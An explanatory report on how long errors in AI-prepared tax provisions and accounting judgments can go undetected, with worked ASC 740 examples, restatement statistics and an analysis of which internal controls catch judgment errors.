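# How long errors in AI-prepared tax and accounting judgments can go undetected

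## Tax provisions, accounting judgments and the checks on them

A tax provision is the income tax expense a company reports in its accounts for a period. It seldom equals the tax the company pays for that period, because accounting rules and tax law count income at different times and sometimes count different things. US companies determine it under ASC 740, the income tax section of US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Some of the work is calculation, but much of the rest is judgment about future profits or what a tax authority would accept. Other figures in the accounts, such as the value of a struggling subsidiary, also depend on judgment.

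Companies now use AI systems to help prepare such figures. When a system misreads a rule or starts from a bad assumption, the wrong figure goes to the same reviewers, auditors and tax officials as a person's mistake would. Nobody has yet compiled data on how long AI-made accounting errors last, so any estimate has to rely on the record of human errors.

### How a company builds a provision

RSM's *Accounting for Income Taxes* (2025), a guide from an accounting firm, calculates the current tax of a fictional ABC Company that earns $50,000,000 before tax. ABC first subtracts a net $75,000 of permanent differences, which never reverse: $100,000 of bond interest that the example treats as tax-free, less $25,000 of meal costs that ABC cannot deduct. It then adds a net $950,000 of temporary differences, which reverse in later years. These are mostly expenses, such as bonuses and inventory reserves,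 that ABC has charged against its profit but cannot yet deduct on a tax return. Taxable income is $50,875,000, and at a combined federal and state rate of 25% the current tax is $12,718,750.

Deferred tax accounts for the tax effects of the later reversals. In the simplest illustration in Deloitte's *Income Taxes* (2024), a company buys an asset for $100, deducts the whole cost on its first tax return and spreads the cost over five years in its accounts. After a year, the asset's value is $80 in the accounts and zero for tax purposes. The company will pay more tax later because it took the deduction early, so it now records a deferred tax liability of $20, assuming a 25% tax rate. A deferred tax asset is a future tax saving recorded now, for example from past losses that can offset later profits. ABC's net deferred tax asset grew by $237,500 over the year, which reduces its total provision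 to $12,481,250.

That total is 25% of pretax income less the permanent differences. Temporary differences only move tax between the current and deferred lines, so total tax expense depends on whether each difference is labeled permanent or temporary. Suppose the preparer had labeled the bond interest temporary. Current tax would still match the tax return and every sum would be right, but ABC would also book a $25,000 liability for tax it will never owe. This is a judgment error, meaning a wrong assumption, classification or reading of a rule, carried through with correct arithmetic. An arithmetic error is a wrong sum, link, rate or data transfer, and anyone who recomputes or reconciles the figures should find it.

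A company must also reduce a deferred tax asset with a valuation allowance if it is more likely than not (a chance above 50%) that some of the asset will go unused. Past losses, for example, save tax only if there is income to set them against. The valuation-allowance volume of RSM's *Accounting for Income Taxes* (2025) ranks four sources of such income from most to least verifiable: profits of earlier years, where the law allows a company to carry losses back; the reversal of existing deferred tax liabilities; tax planning; and forecast profits.

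In one of RSM's examples, a company with recent losses has a $4,000,000 deferred tax asset from those losses and a $4,000,000 deferred tax liability on a trademark. The two do not fully cancel, because federal tax losses that arose after 2017 can offset only 80% of a year's taxable income, so the company needs an $800,000 allowance. In *Common Income Tax Accounting Pitfalls*, Laminack and Dismuke (2016) warned against simply netting the two and called missed items of this type a leading cause of restatements. Under the general rule they gave, a liability on an asset with no fixed life, such as the trademark, could not support the deferred tax asset at all. Someone who applied that older rule to today's non-expiring losses would record an allowance for the full $4,000,000.

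The last component is the uncertain tax position, a tax treatment that the authority might reject. A preparer may sign a US tax return containing a position with a 40% chance of being upheld, but the accounting rules are stricter. According to the uncertain-positions volume of RSM's *Accounting for Income Taxes* (2025), the company first judges whether the position would more likely than not be upheld on its technical merits. If not, the company records no benefit. If so, it records the largest amount that it has a better than 50% chance of keeping in a settlement. At both steps it must assume that the authority knows all the relevant facts, so the chance of escaping an audit does not count. For a position worth $100, management might see a 5% chance of keeping all of it, a 25% chance of keeping $80, 25% for $60, 20% for $50, and 25% for less than $50. The chance of keeping at least $80 is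 then 30%, and the chance of keeping at least $60 is 55%, so the company records $60.

### Why two competent people reach different figures

In that example, moving five percentage points of probability from the $60 outcome to the $50 outcome lowers the answer to $50. It would probably be hard to prove that 25% was the right probability for the $60 outcome and 20% was wrong. The guidance reprinted in Deloitte's *Implementation Guidance and Illustrations* bases the measurement on management's best judgment of what the company would ultimately accept in a settlement. On valuation allowances, RSM says that nobody will ever determine the likelihood in purely mathematical terms.

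Forecasts can also affect tax provisions in less obvious places. RSM reproduces a case from the standard in which a company has $2,400 of temporary differences and a tax rate that rises in stages. Under the same tax law and with the same arithmetic, its deferred tax liability is $960 if it expects profits in the years when the differences reverse, and $1,080 if it expects losses that it can only carry forward.

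Outside tax, four kinds of accounting are often described as "complex". Impairment means writing down an asset that is no longer worth its amount in the books, and the test usually depends on projected cash flows. Fair value is an estimate of what an item would sell for, and it comes from a model where no market exists. Classifying an instrument as debt or equity requires interpreting contract terms, which two accountants may weigh differently. Revenue timing depends on when the company has done what it promised the customer. *Bringing Darkness to Light* (Schmidt and Wilkins, 2013) mentions a case at the manufacturer Jabil Circuit, whose audit committee re-examined sales to two customers and concluded that the evidence did not support $6 million of revenue from an earlier year.

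These areas account for a large share of known mistakes. The Center for Audit Quality's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* covers 5,793 restatements, or corrections of published accounts, announced from 2013 to 2022. Of these, 30% involved accruals, reserves and estimates, and 20% involved financing items such as debt, equity and derivatives. These figures include only errors that people caught and announced, so the shares among all errors may differ.

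### A wrong estimate is not always an error

An estimate can miss by a wide margin without being an error if it made proper use of the information available at the time. *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections* (2024), by the accounting firm BDO, quotes the accounting standard's definition of an error, which covers mathematical mistakes, mistakes in applying GAAP, and "oversight or misuse of facts that existed at the time". It gives the example of a company's allowance for loans that customers will not repay. Revising the allowance because new unemployment figures have come out is a change in estimate, which is recorded in the current accounts and leaves earlier ones unchanged. Revising it because the company accidentally left out some data, or used old data when newer data was available, corrects an error.

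Whether a tax correction counts as an error or a change in estimate depends on whether the information was "known or knowable" when the accounts were issued. ABC issued its accounts on 5 February. On 10 February its board approved paying $500,000 of bonuses early, which made them deductible a year sooner. The return ABC filed in September also showed $327,000 more depreciation than the estimate in the accounts. Corrections for differences between the filed return and the earlier provision are called return-to-provision adjustments, and RSM treats both of these as changes in estimate. If the board had approved the early payment on 3 February, the $500,000 would look like an error, because the decision would have been known before the accounts were issued.

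Only an error or a deliberate departure from the rules makes a misstatement. RSM says that telling an error from a change in estimate takes significant judgment, and people at the company that produced the figure are usually the first to judge. They have some reason to call it a change in estimate, since that leaves last year's accounts alone. A badly reasoned valuation allowance that events later contradict can look like a reasonable estimate that turned out wrong. Any count of accounting errors therefore misses some, and it is unclear how many.

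### Who checks the figure, and when

Inside the company, the first defence is internal control over financial reporting, the procedures a company uses to prevent or find misstatements in its own accounts. These include management review controls, in which a qualified person examines a figure and its assumptions and follows up anything unexpected. If a control failure leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will get through, it is a material weakness, which a listed company must disclose. The Center for Audit Quality found that companies that restated their accounts were more likely to have control problems, but that management's disclosures of material weaknesses did not predict restatements.

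US listed companies file quarterly reports (10-Qs) and annual reports (10-Ks) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. For a company whose financial year ends on 31 December, the checks run roughly as follows.

| Check | Who does it | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Tax or accounting staff, with or without AI | The weeks after each quarter or year ends |
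| Company review | Senior finance staff, then the audit committee | Before each filing |
| Quarterly review | External auditor, mainly by questions and comparisons | Before each 10-Q, due 40 or 45 days after the quarter |
| Annual audit | External auditor, testing evidence | Before the 10-K, due 60, 75 or 90 days after year-end |
| Tax return | Tax staff or an outside preparer | 15 April, or 15 October with an extension |
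| Tax examination | Tax authority, for the returns it selects | Generally within three years of filing |
| Regulator's review | SEC staff | At least once every three years |

For a judgment made at year-end, these checks come in a slightly different order, with the annual audit first and the next quarterly review in spring. The intervals between checks also vary. ABC published its accounts in February and filed its tax return in mid-September. A listed company on that timetable would have published two quarterly reports in between, so an error that surfaced with the return would already be in three sets of accounts.

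Companies can re-examine their tax judgments each quarter, but they may not do so. Laminack and Dismuke observed that many companies roll their tax positions forward and repeat the previous period's steps. A wrong judgment that goes undetected in one period can therefore become the starting point for the next.

Interim reviews may also become less frequent. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). An auditor would review the half-year accounts but would not need to audit them, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* explains. A company that chose semiannual reporting would have one interim review a year instead of three. The change was still a proposal in late November,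 when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticised it for overstating the benefits and understating the harms.

### Materiality and the two kinds of restatement

Once someone finds an error, the company has to decide whether it is material. Under the US Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Both size and context matter, so a small error may well be material if it turns a loss into a profit. Grant Thornton's *Evaluating and correcting financial statement errors* lists seven sources of guidance for the decision but says it still takes significant judgment. BDO lists arguments that have failed to persuade SEC staff, including that another error offsets this one and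 that other companies made the same mistake. Companies might often make the second argument if many of them relied on the same AI tool.

How visible the correction is depends on whether the error is material. If the error is clearly immaterial to both the old accounts and the current ones, the company fixes it in the current period as an out-of-period adjustment, generally with no disclosure. If the old accounts were materially wrong, the company must reissue them, which is called a "Big R" restatement. Within four business days of reaching that conclusion, it must also file a Form 8-K warning investors not to rely on the old figures.

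A "little r" restatement falls between the two. The error was immaterial to each past year, but correcting all of it at once would distort the current year, so the company revises the earlier figures when it presents them for comparison in its new accounts. BDO notes that this often happens when a small error has built up over several periods. For example, an error of $2 million a year might be immaterial, but a $10 million correction after five years might be material. Some little r restatements therefore correct errors that lasted a long time because they were small. Big R cases made up 28% of restatements at the start of the period the Center for Audit Quality studied, 18% seven years later, and 38% in 2022.

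### Three intervals that are easy to confuse

People use "how long the error lasted" to mean at least three things. Suppose a company gets a valuation allowance wrong in its 2022 accounts, published in March 2023. It repeats the mistake in its 2023 and 2024 accounts and in its report for the first quarter of 2025. A new tax manager notices the mistake on 10 July 2025. The company warns investors within days and publishes corrected figures on 10 October.

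Misstatement duration is the number of periods an error affects. Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, measure it in consecutive annual reports, so the duration in this case is 3. An error corrected before it reaches an annual report has a duration of 0.

The error went undetected for about 28 months, from the first wrong publication to the day the manager noticed it. This is what "undetected" ordinarily means, but researchers often start counting from a different point. Hirschey, Smith and Wilson (2015), in *The Timeliness of Restatement Disclosures and Financial Reporting Credibility*, measure from the end of the misstated period to the announcement of the restatement, which gives three and a half months for the same error.

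The third interval runs from discovery of the error to disclosure of the corrected figures, and it lasted 92 days in the example. Schmidt and Wilkins call it the "dark period", and it also averaged about 92 days in their sample of 154 restatements. The sample included only cases where the first notice gave no usable figures, so the interval is probably shorter in a typical restatement. The misstated periods in the sample averaged 3.26 years.

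Singer and Zhang use a misstatement's duration as a proxy for the time to discovery. The two are similar when a company repeats an error until someone stops it, as with the valuation allowance above, but they can differ for a one-time error. A misclassification confined to a single annual report has a duration of 1 whether someone finds it after six months or six years.

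## How AI systems get a tax or accounting judgment wrong

Tax departments used automation long before generative AI. Those older tools always give the same output for a given input, as Stuart Lang of the accounting firm EY explains in Bloomberg Government's *AI Era Requires Continuous Tax and Finance Transformation* (2026). Generative AI can handle ambiguity and missing data, but it may give different answers to the same question. That flexibility makes it useful for judgments like a valuation allowance, but also allows it to give a wrong answer with a fluent explanation and no error message.

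### Where AI enters the accounts

The highest estimate of adoption comes from BDO's *Beyond adoption* (2026), a November survey of 200 finance leaders. In it, 99% said their organization used AI to generate or inform at least one estimate or judgment that its external auditor reviews. BDO mentions forecasts, tax calculations, valuations and impairment assessments. The 99% would include a company that only used a chatbot to summarize market data for one valuation, as well as one whose AI system drafts the entire provision. BDO sells audits and advice to companies like these, and most other surveys on this subject also come from accounting firms or software vendors, so these surveys may overstate how fast AI is spreading.

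Tax departments seem to be further behind. Lang describes EY's own 2025 survey, in which 75% of tax and finance functions were in the earliest phases of deploying generative AI, and 39% felt at least moderately prepared to deploy AI agents. The finance chief of a luxury goods retailer told EY that the retailer was not yet ready to use AI to make a tax filing. Thomson Reuters, which sells tax software, surveyed 170 tax leaders with the Tax Executives Institute, an association of in-house tax professionals. In the resulting *2026 Corporate Tax Department Technology Report* (2026), 55% of departments were in a "reactive" phase, with some processes automated but little time freed for forward-looking work.

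These results can all be true, because using AI for one estimate is much easier than rebuilding a department around it, and the EY figures are a year older than BDO's. Expectations have also changed quickly. In the previous year's survey, summarized in the Tax Executives Institute's *Corporate tax departments take the first steps towards a tech-enabled future*, few departments were adopting generative AI, but a vast majority of respondents expected it to be central to their work within five years. Thomson Reuters reported that by 2026 they expected this within one to two years.

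A few companies already use AI in the tax provision itself. Accounting Today's *Lessons from the ROI of Generative AI panel* (2026), an article supplied by a commercial partner, reports a conference discussion among three in-house tax leaders at listed software companies. They described uses of AI in the quarterly provision and in the checks a buyer makes before an acquisition. As volunteers on a panel, they are probably not typical.

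AI can also reach a provision through people and systems outside the tax department. In a survey of more than 1,000 US tax professionals by CPA.com and Blue J, which sells AI software for tax research, 60% used AI for tax research at least weekly, up from 33% in 2025, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Blue J and CPA.com Survey Finds AI Adoption Among Tax Firms*. Accounting Today's *Tax research AI usage doubles, more considering alternative billing* reports that 90% of respondents used public models such as ChatGPT or Claude. A company that keeps AI out of its own tax department may therefore still rely on an adviser's memo written with AI help.

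AI-generated forecasts can also introduce errors into tax and accounting judgments. RSM's *How embedded AI is changing financial reporting risk* (2026) points out that AI can affect the accounts without posting a journal entry, because it already feeds forecasting models, pricing decisions and inventory management. In RSM's survey of middle-market organizations, 86% had integrated AI into their operations at least partially, and someone outside finance was usually responsible for the AI strategy. Tax staff might therefore use a sales forecast from another department's model to support a valuation allowance without knowing how the forecast was produced. KPMG's 2026 paper on corporate controllers reported that most finance organizations can manage the AI they know about but have no reliable way to account for all the AI in use. Employees now build automated workflows on their own, with little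 technical effort.

### What goes wrong

Danny Werfel, a former commissioner of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), lists 15 risks for tax preparers in *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation*, published in The Tax Adviser. Some are technical. For example, a model that drafts tax positions might invent a citation, misread a threshold in a statute or apply an outdated interpretation. His examples are hypothetical and mostly concern tax returns, but the same mistakes could occur in a tax provision.

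An AI system that learns from old text can easily apply outdated law. The rule that Laminack and Dismuke gave in 2016 for assets such as trademarks was sound at the time, and their article is still available. An AI system that relied on it for RSM's trademark company would record an allowance of $4,000,000 instead of $800,000. Every number would be correct under the old rule, and a reviewer who learned the subject before 2018 might find the answer reassuring.

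Giving the system access to current law should help, but the system itself can also change. Werfel's *A Risk Framework for the Use of AI in Tax Administration* describes a hypothetical tax authority chatbot whose answers on a tax credit shift over 18 months as the vendor updates the underlying model, though no single answer is obviously wrong. If the same thing happened to a system preparing a company's tax provision, it could treat an item differently from last year even though neither the law nor the facts had changed. A reviewer might mistake the difference for an ordinary change in estimate.

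In other cases the system has the right rule but lacks a fact. In one of Werfel's examples, a preparer accepts an AI tool's suggestion of a home office deduction without checking that the client uses the room exclusively for work, and the IRS later disallows it. If ABC's board had approved the early bonuses before the accounts came out, an AI system without the board minutes would still have treated them as not yet deductible. Lang reports that 91% of the functions in EY's survey keep their data in too many separate places, especially on local hard drives. An AI system has only the files someone has connected to it, so it could miss a planned factory closure that a tax manager hears about at a meeting.

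Classification errors often begin when the system reads a document. In another of Werfel's scenarios, a tool misreads a code on a W-2, the US form that reports an employee's wages, and treats a health insurance premium as taxable pay. Nobody notices until the tax authority sends the taxpayer a notice. Parseur, a vendor of data-extraction software, found in December 2025 that 88% of US business leaders were at least somewhat confident in the data feeding their AI and analytics systems, but 69% of those leaders found errors in data taken from documents at least sometimes, according to Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*. An extraction error that changes an amount is an arithmetic error, and someone can find it by comparing the figure with the document. If the amount is right but the label is wrong, as with ABC's bond interest, the totals still agree.

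An unsupported forecast can change a figure even more, as in an impairment test. Suppose a business unit should produce $10 million of cash next year, and the company discounts future cash at 10% a year. If the cash grows by 2% a year forever, the unit is worth $10 million divided by 8%, or $125 million. At 3% growth, the divisor is 7% and the unit is worth about $143 million. If the unit has a book value of $135 million, the company must write off $10 million in the first case and nothing in the second. An AI system that took 3% from an optimistic industry report would eliminate the write-down, and anyone who recomputed the value at that rate would also get $143 million.

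The best-known failure is probably citing authority that does not exist. Gaetano reported in *False info, real problems* (September 2026) that even the world's largest accounting firms had not controlled AI's tendency to generate false information. But a fictitious ruling is relatively easy to detect, because a search for it finds nothing. A real ruling cited for a point it does not support is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to read the ruling and compare its facts with the company's.

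Finally, an AI system can apply a correct rule to the wrong entity. A multinational group publishes one set of accounts, but its subsidiaries generally pay tax separately under the laws of their own countries. US accounting rules therefore require a company to calculate deferred taxes for each tax-paying component in each jurisdiction. A profitable parent may easily use its own past losses while a foreign subsidiary will never use its losses. A system that looks only at the group's results could easily miss that difference.

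### A missing $18 million allowance

A hypothetical US group has pretax income of $200 million and, for simplicity, no permanent differences. Every country where it operates taxes profit at 21%, so tax at that rate is $42 million. A loss-making foreign subsidiary has built up tax losses of about $86 million, and the group carries a deferred tax asset of $18 million for the tax these losses might save. This year the subsidiary lost its largest customer. It has no realistic prospect of making a profit, so the group now needs a valuation allowance for the full $18 million.

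An AI system prepares the provision and records no allowance. In its memo, it cites the more-likely-than-not test and relies on the group's long record of profits. But in the subsidiary's country, the losses can offset only the subsidiary's own profits. The group reports $42 million of tax and $158 million of net income. With the allowance, tax would be $60 million and net income $140 million, so the reported net income is almost 13% too high.

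Now suppose that the system makes the right judgment and lists the $18 million allowance on its schedule of deferred taxes, but leaves that line out of the total. The ledger uses the individual lines, but the draft accounts use the total, so the draft again shows $42 million of tax and $158 million of net income. The table compares the results that three routine checks would give for each error, assuming that the group also has $22 million of other deferred tax assets that need no allowance.

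| Check | Missing allowance | Mis-added schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the deferred tax schedule again | $18m + $22m = $40m, and the total is $40m: **passes** | $18m + $22m − $18m = $22m, but the total is $40m: **fails** |
| Compare the schedule's total with the ledger | $40m in both: **passes** | $40m on the schedule, $22m in the ledger: **fails** |
| Reconcile pretax income with tax expense | 21% of $200m is $42m, and the draft has $42m: **passes** | $42m plus the $18m allowance is $60m, but the draft has $42m: **fails** |

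The mis-added schedule fails every check, so the company would probably find it during the week it prepares its accounts, but no check catches the missing allowance. The wrong judgment even makes the last reconciliation, where the company explains why its tax differs from the standard rate, look cleaner. A correct provision would show a rate of 30% in this case, including nine percentage points from the allowance that somebody would need to explain. The wrong provision shows exactly the standard 21%, so a reviewer has less to ask about.

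Other records would also be consistent with the wrong figure. The subsidiary's tax returns would show the losses, and its tax payments would be the same with or without a valuation allowance. To find the error, someone has to ask whether the subsidiary will ever earn enough to use its losses, and a management review control may or may not prompt that question.

Real tax provisions are more complicated than this example. An experienced tax accountant would check a deferred tax asset early if the subsidiary holding it kept losing money, so this error may be easier to catch than most judgment errors. Some arithmetic errors also pass reconciliations. If the same AI system had sent the wrong total to both the ledger and the draft accounts, the two figures would have matched, but adding up the schedule again would still have exposed the mistake.

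### When the error carries forward

The missing allowance would also affect later accounts. If nobody notices it and the subsidiary loses another $20 million the following year, the AI system would start from the previous year's schedule, add $4.2 million to the deferred tax asset and again record no allowance. The asset would then be too high by $22.2 million. The schedule would still reconcile, because the opening balance would match the previous year's published accounts and the increase would match the new loss.

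In AccountingBench, a 2025 benchmark from the company Penrose, AI models closed a company's books month after month, and their mistakes built up over successive closes. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the test's error rates are a poor guide to current systems. But any system or person that rolls figures forward without checking them against the original evidence can still start a new period from a wrong balance.

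It is also unclear how well a model's bookkeeping score predicts the quality of its judgments. A tester can grade a bank reconciliation against the bank statement, but a valuation allowance has no equivalent document, so experts would first have to agree on an answer, or at least a range of acceptable ones. A model could therefore become almost perfect at the kind of checking that catches a mis-added schedule and still omit the $18 million allowance. As models make fewer arithmetic errors, judgment errors will probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

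### How many errors get out

Some executives already know of AI errors that got past their company's checks. Workiva, which sells financial-reporting software, published *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* in August 2026. The survey covered 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals in North America, Latin America, Europe and Asia-Pacific, including 847 C-level executives. Of the executives, 84% were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review, but 26% said that "internal audits have detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members".

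The confidence question concerned AI outputs in annual reports, according to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*. Among practitioners, 76% were confident, compared with 84% of executives, whom Accounting Today splits into 45% very confident and 39% somewhat confident. Press accounts of the 26% differ on whether the errors were caught before they reached outsiders or the board. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, wrote that internal audits had caught them in time. Workiva itself said the errors had already reached those groups, as did FM magazine, so Lagonsin's version looks like a misreading.

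Since 84% and 26% add up to 110%, at least 10% of the executives must have given both answers. The two answers can be consistent, because someone can know of one bad error and still believe that the output is usually accurate. The wording of the question probably matters a lot too, since being "somewhat confident" is a much weaker commitment than complete trust. In a survey that the vendor Maximor AI commissioned, only 14% of chief financial officers completely trusted AI to deliver accurate accounting data on its own, as CFO Dive reported, and 97% of respondents considered human oversight critical.

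The 26% is a share of executives, so it isn't an error rate for AI output. An error that reached the board may have been in a draft that the company corrected before publication, and an error that reached outsiders may have been in a sustainability report. Workiva's release has no information on how many of the errors were in financial statements, how large they were, how long they lasted, or whether any led to a restatement or a material weakness. The result does suggest that AI errors get past the first reviewers at a fair number of companies. But it covers only errors that internal auditors later found, so it is little evidence about judgment errors like the missing allowance.

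Counting the restatements that companies blame on AI would not settle the matter either, because a company can blame AI only if it knows that an AI system helped produce the figure, and many companies keep poor records of this. KPMG (2026) found that only 29% of organizations track where AI adoption fails, and that 42% are fully ready to give an auditor assurance over finance processes that use AI. In BDO's survey, 95% of finance leaders felt at least somewhat prepared to explain AI-generated figures to their auditor, but only 49% had the documentation and processes to substantiate all of them. If the group with the missing allowance lacked this documentation, it might restate its accounts and blame the error on weak review, without ever learning that an AI system had made the original judgment.

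## Which company controls catch judgment errors

Most accounting controls compare a figure with something else, such as the ledger, last year's accounts or a reviewer's own expectation. They can find an error only if it makes the two differ. The provision without the $18 million allowance agreed with the ledger, the tax returns and the standard tax rate, because none of these depends on whether the foreign subsidiary will ever earn a profit. A control is more likely to catch a judgment error if it compares the figure with something that comes from different facts, or from someone who has not already accepted the preparer's assumption.

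### Checks on the calculation

Recomputation repeats the arithmetic from the same inputs, and reconciliation compares the result with another record of the same amount. Together they catch most arithmetic errors, but neither tests the assumptions behind the inputs.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, gives a similar example from outside tax in its 2013 staff alert, *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*: a control over the recorded amounts of customers' unpaid bills may not be precise enough to detect errors in the value of the overdue ones. A customer may owe exactly what the ledger shows and still be unable to pay. Similarly, the subsidiary's $86 million of tax losses can be real and correctly added up, but worth nothing to the group.

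Automated system checks compare each entry with a programmed rule. They typically reject a tax rate that is missing from the company's rate table or block a journal entry that does not balance. A company can also turn part of a judgment into a rule, for example by flagging every subsidiary that has a deferred tax asset, three years of losses and no valuation allowance. That rule would probably have flagged the missing $18 million. It would not flag a subsidiary that was profitable until it lost its main customer last month. Someone also has to review each flag before clearing it, and the review helps little if that person only reads the AI system's memo.

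Some companies use the AI system's own confidence as a check. Emett and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*, give the example of a system that posts matched transactions automatically only when its confidence exceeds a tested threshold, and sends the rest to a person. They wrote this guidance for COSO, a private body whose framework most US listed companies use to assess their controls. A confidence threshold makes sense for matching because the company can test it against matches it knows to be right, but it is a weaker check on judgments. The guidance warns that generative AI can be confidently wrong, and a system that has applied a sound rule to the wrong entity may be very confident.

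Under *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for audits of internal control, an automated control generally carries less risk than one that depends on a person, as long as the company's general IT controls work. That is reasonable for software that applies the same rule every time, but less clearly so for a generative AI system, whose answers may change when the vendor updates the model.

### Why comparison with last year passes a repeated error

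In variance analysis, a reviewer compares this year's figure with last year's, or with a budget, and asks someone to explain any large difference. This works well for errors that break a pattern. In one illustrative case from Emett and colleagues, an AI process records expenses based on a supplier's past invoices. When the supplier switches from monthly to quarterly billing, the process fails to record that month's expense. The accounting team finds the omission in its month-end variance analysis because a regular cost has disappeared.

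The missing allowance does not break any pattern. Suppose the subsidiary needed no allowance the year before it lost its largest customer, and it lost another $20 million the year after.

| | Year before | Year the customer left | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct allowance | $0 | $18.0m | $22.2m |
| Reported allowance | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Shortfall | $0 | $18.0m | $22.2m |
| Change the reviewer sees | | $0 | $0 |

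The change in the reported figure equals the change in the correct figure minus the change in the shortfall. That is $18 million minus $18 million in the year the customer left, and $4.2 million minus $4.2 million in the following year. The reported figure therefore doesn't change in either year, so the comparison passes even in the first year, before the error has repeated. If the shortfall then stayed the same size, the reported change would be correct each year, even though every balance was wrong.

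Variance analysis would flag the correction, though. If a new tax manager recorded the proper allowance the following year, it would jump from zero to $22.2 million and somebody would have to explain why. Comparing results with a budget would probably not catch the error either, because the budget would have used the usual 21% tax rate. The PCAOB cautioned in a 2013 alert that comparisons with budgets or forecasts might not be precise enough for complex or unpredictable accounts. Variance analysis could catch more errors if the company also looked for figures that stayed the same when the business had changed, such as the allowance at a subsidiary whose sales had collapsed.

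### What a checklist can find

A checklist mainly helps people find steps that someone forgot. If one question is "Has the company assessed the need for a valuation allowance?", the preparer in the example can truthfully answer yes and attach the AI system's memo. A more specific question would work better: for each subsidiary with a deferred tax asset, which future income can its losses offset under local law, and where is the forecast? Anyone who tried to answer that for the foreign subsidiary would find no forecast of its profits.

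Checklists also go out of date. BDO's *Five Common Flaws Related to Income Tax Controls* warns that many public companies have not refreshed their income tax controls since they first put them in place under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A checklist last updated before 2018 would not include the 80% limit on newer federal tax losses, so it would not catch the error if an AI system applied the older rule.

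### What makes a management review precise enough

A management review control relies on a person's judgment, so it could in principle catch any of these errors, but whether it does depends heavily on how the reviewer works. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed companies to assess their internal controls every year, and auditors of the larger ones must give their own opinion on those controls. Companies therefore have good reason to design reviews that will pass an audit under AS 2201.

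AS 2201 has only a general test of precision, which a review passes if it would detect a material misstatement in time. The PCAOB's 2013 alert creates no new rules, but it lists in more detail what auditors should consider. Most of that list can be summarized in five points.

The reviewer needs a sufficiently precise **expectation** of what the figure should be. The alert notes that a review of revenue by location or product line is normally more precise than a review of the company total. In the example, a reviewer who expects a group tax rate of about 21% will be satisfied with the draft. A reviewer who checks each subsidiary and knows about the lost customer will expect an allowance of around $18 million and notice that it is missing. It is safer to write the expectation down before opening the draft, because someone who reads the AI system's memo first may adopt its reasoning.

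A review becomes less precise as its threshold for following up differences gets closer to the amount that would be material. Suppose a corporate group considers $10 million material and its reviewer investigates only differences above $9 million. The reviewer would follow up an $18 million gap but ignore four subsidiaries with missing allowances of $4 million each, a total of $16 million.

A review based on a system-generated report is only as reliable as the report, so the auditor should test the controls over the report's completeness and accuracy as well as the review itself. This is especially important if the same AI system prepared both the provision and the reviewer's summary. If the summary left out the lost customer, even a careful reviewer would have little reason to expect an allowance.

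**A competent reviewer.** The reviewer must know enough to spot the problem and have the authority to get it fixed. In the example, the reviewer would need to know that the subsidiary's country does not let the group use its losses. Many companies seem to lack people like this. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* found that in 2021, 48.7% of auditors' adverse assessments of controls cited a lack of trained accounting staff, as did 71.5% of management's own adverse assessments. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2011) reported that some material weaknesses in tax arose because management did not understand its tax department's complex calculations.

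According to the alert, a signature alone is little or no evidence that a review was effective. Auditors should look at how the reviewer identified and investigated significant differences, what the reviewer concluded, and whether the company corrected anything as a result.

Companies often disagree with auditors about how much of this to document. For *Perspectives on Management Review Controls*, Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt (2020) conducted 32 interviews about reviews at eight public companies, 24 with accounting staff and eight with their audit teams. The company staff thought demands for more and more detail had reached severely diminishing returns. Because the reviews involved subjective judgments, each explanation tended to prompt more questions, which required more documentation. Fogarty and colleagues also pointed out that reviewers have biases. A reviewer under pressure to meet an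 earnings target might discount bad news, such as the loss of a customer.

The staff have a point, because documenting a poor review in detail doesn't improve it. But a short record can still help. If the reviewer wrote down what allowance they expected, how much the draft differed and why they accepted the difference, an auditor or a new tax manager could see within minutes whether anyone had considered the subsidiary separately.

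Even a good review may not be enough. For a complex income tax calculation, the alert suggests combining a competent person's review of the whole calculation with other controls over its key parts.

### Independent estimates and specialists

An independent estimate can be a stronger check than a review, because a second person or team works out the figure without seeing the first answer. In the impairment example, one team might assume 2% growth and value the business unit at $125 million, while another assumes 3% and gets about $143 million. They would quickly trace the gap to the growth rate. They still would not know which rate was right, but they would know that the write-down depended on it.

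A second estimate catches errors only if it is independent of the first. If both teams take 3% from the same industry report, they will both get $143 million. In the allowance example, a second preparer who started from the subsidiary's own prospects would get $18 million, but one who started from the group's profit forecast would probably get zero. Doing the work twice is also expensive, so a company would probably do it only for its largest judgments.

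A specialist compares the preparer's reasoning with knowledge that the finance team may not have. A tax adviser in the subsidiary's country could immediately say that the losses can offset only the subsidiary's own profits. But if the company asked the adviser only to confirm the amount of the losses, the adviser would confirm $86 million and the missing allowance would go undetected.

Some evidence suggests that specialists catch unsupported assumptions. The PCAOB's 2013 alert describes a case in which an audit firm's valuation specialist found that a company's fair values were outside a reasonable range because they rested on unsupported assumptions. The company's own controls had missed the problem, and it recorded a significant adjustment after the specialist's finding. This is a single case, and the specialist worked for the auditor, but a specialist inside the company could presumably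 have raised the same objection earlier.

### Past outcomes and test cases

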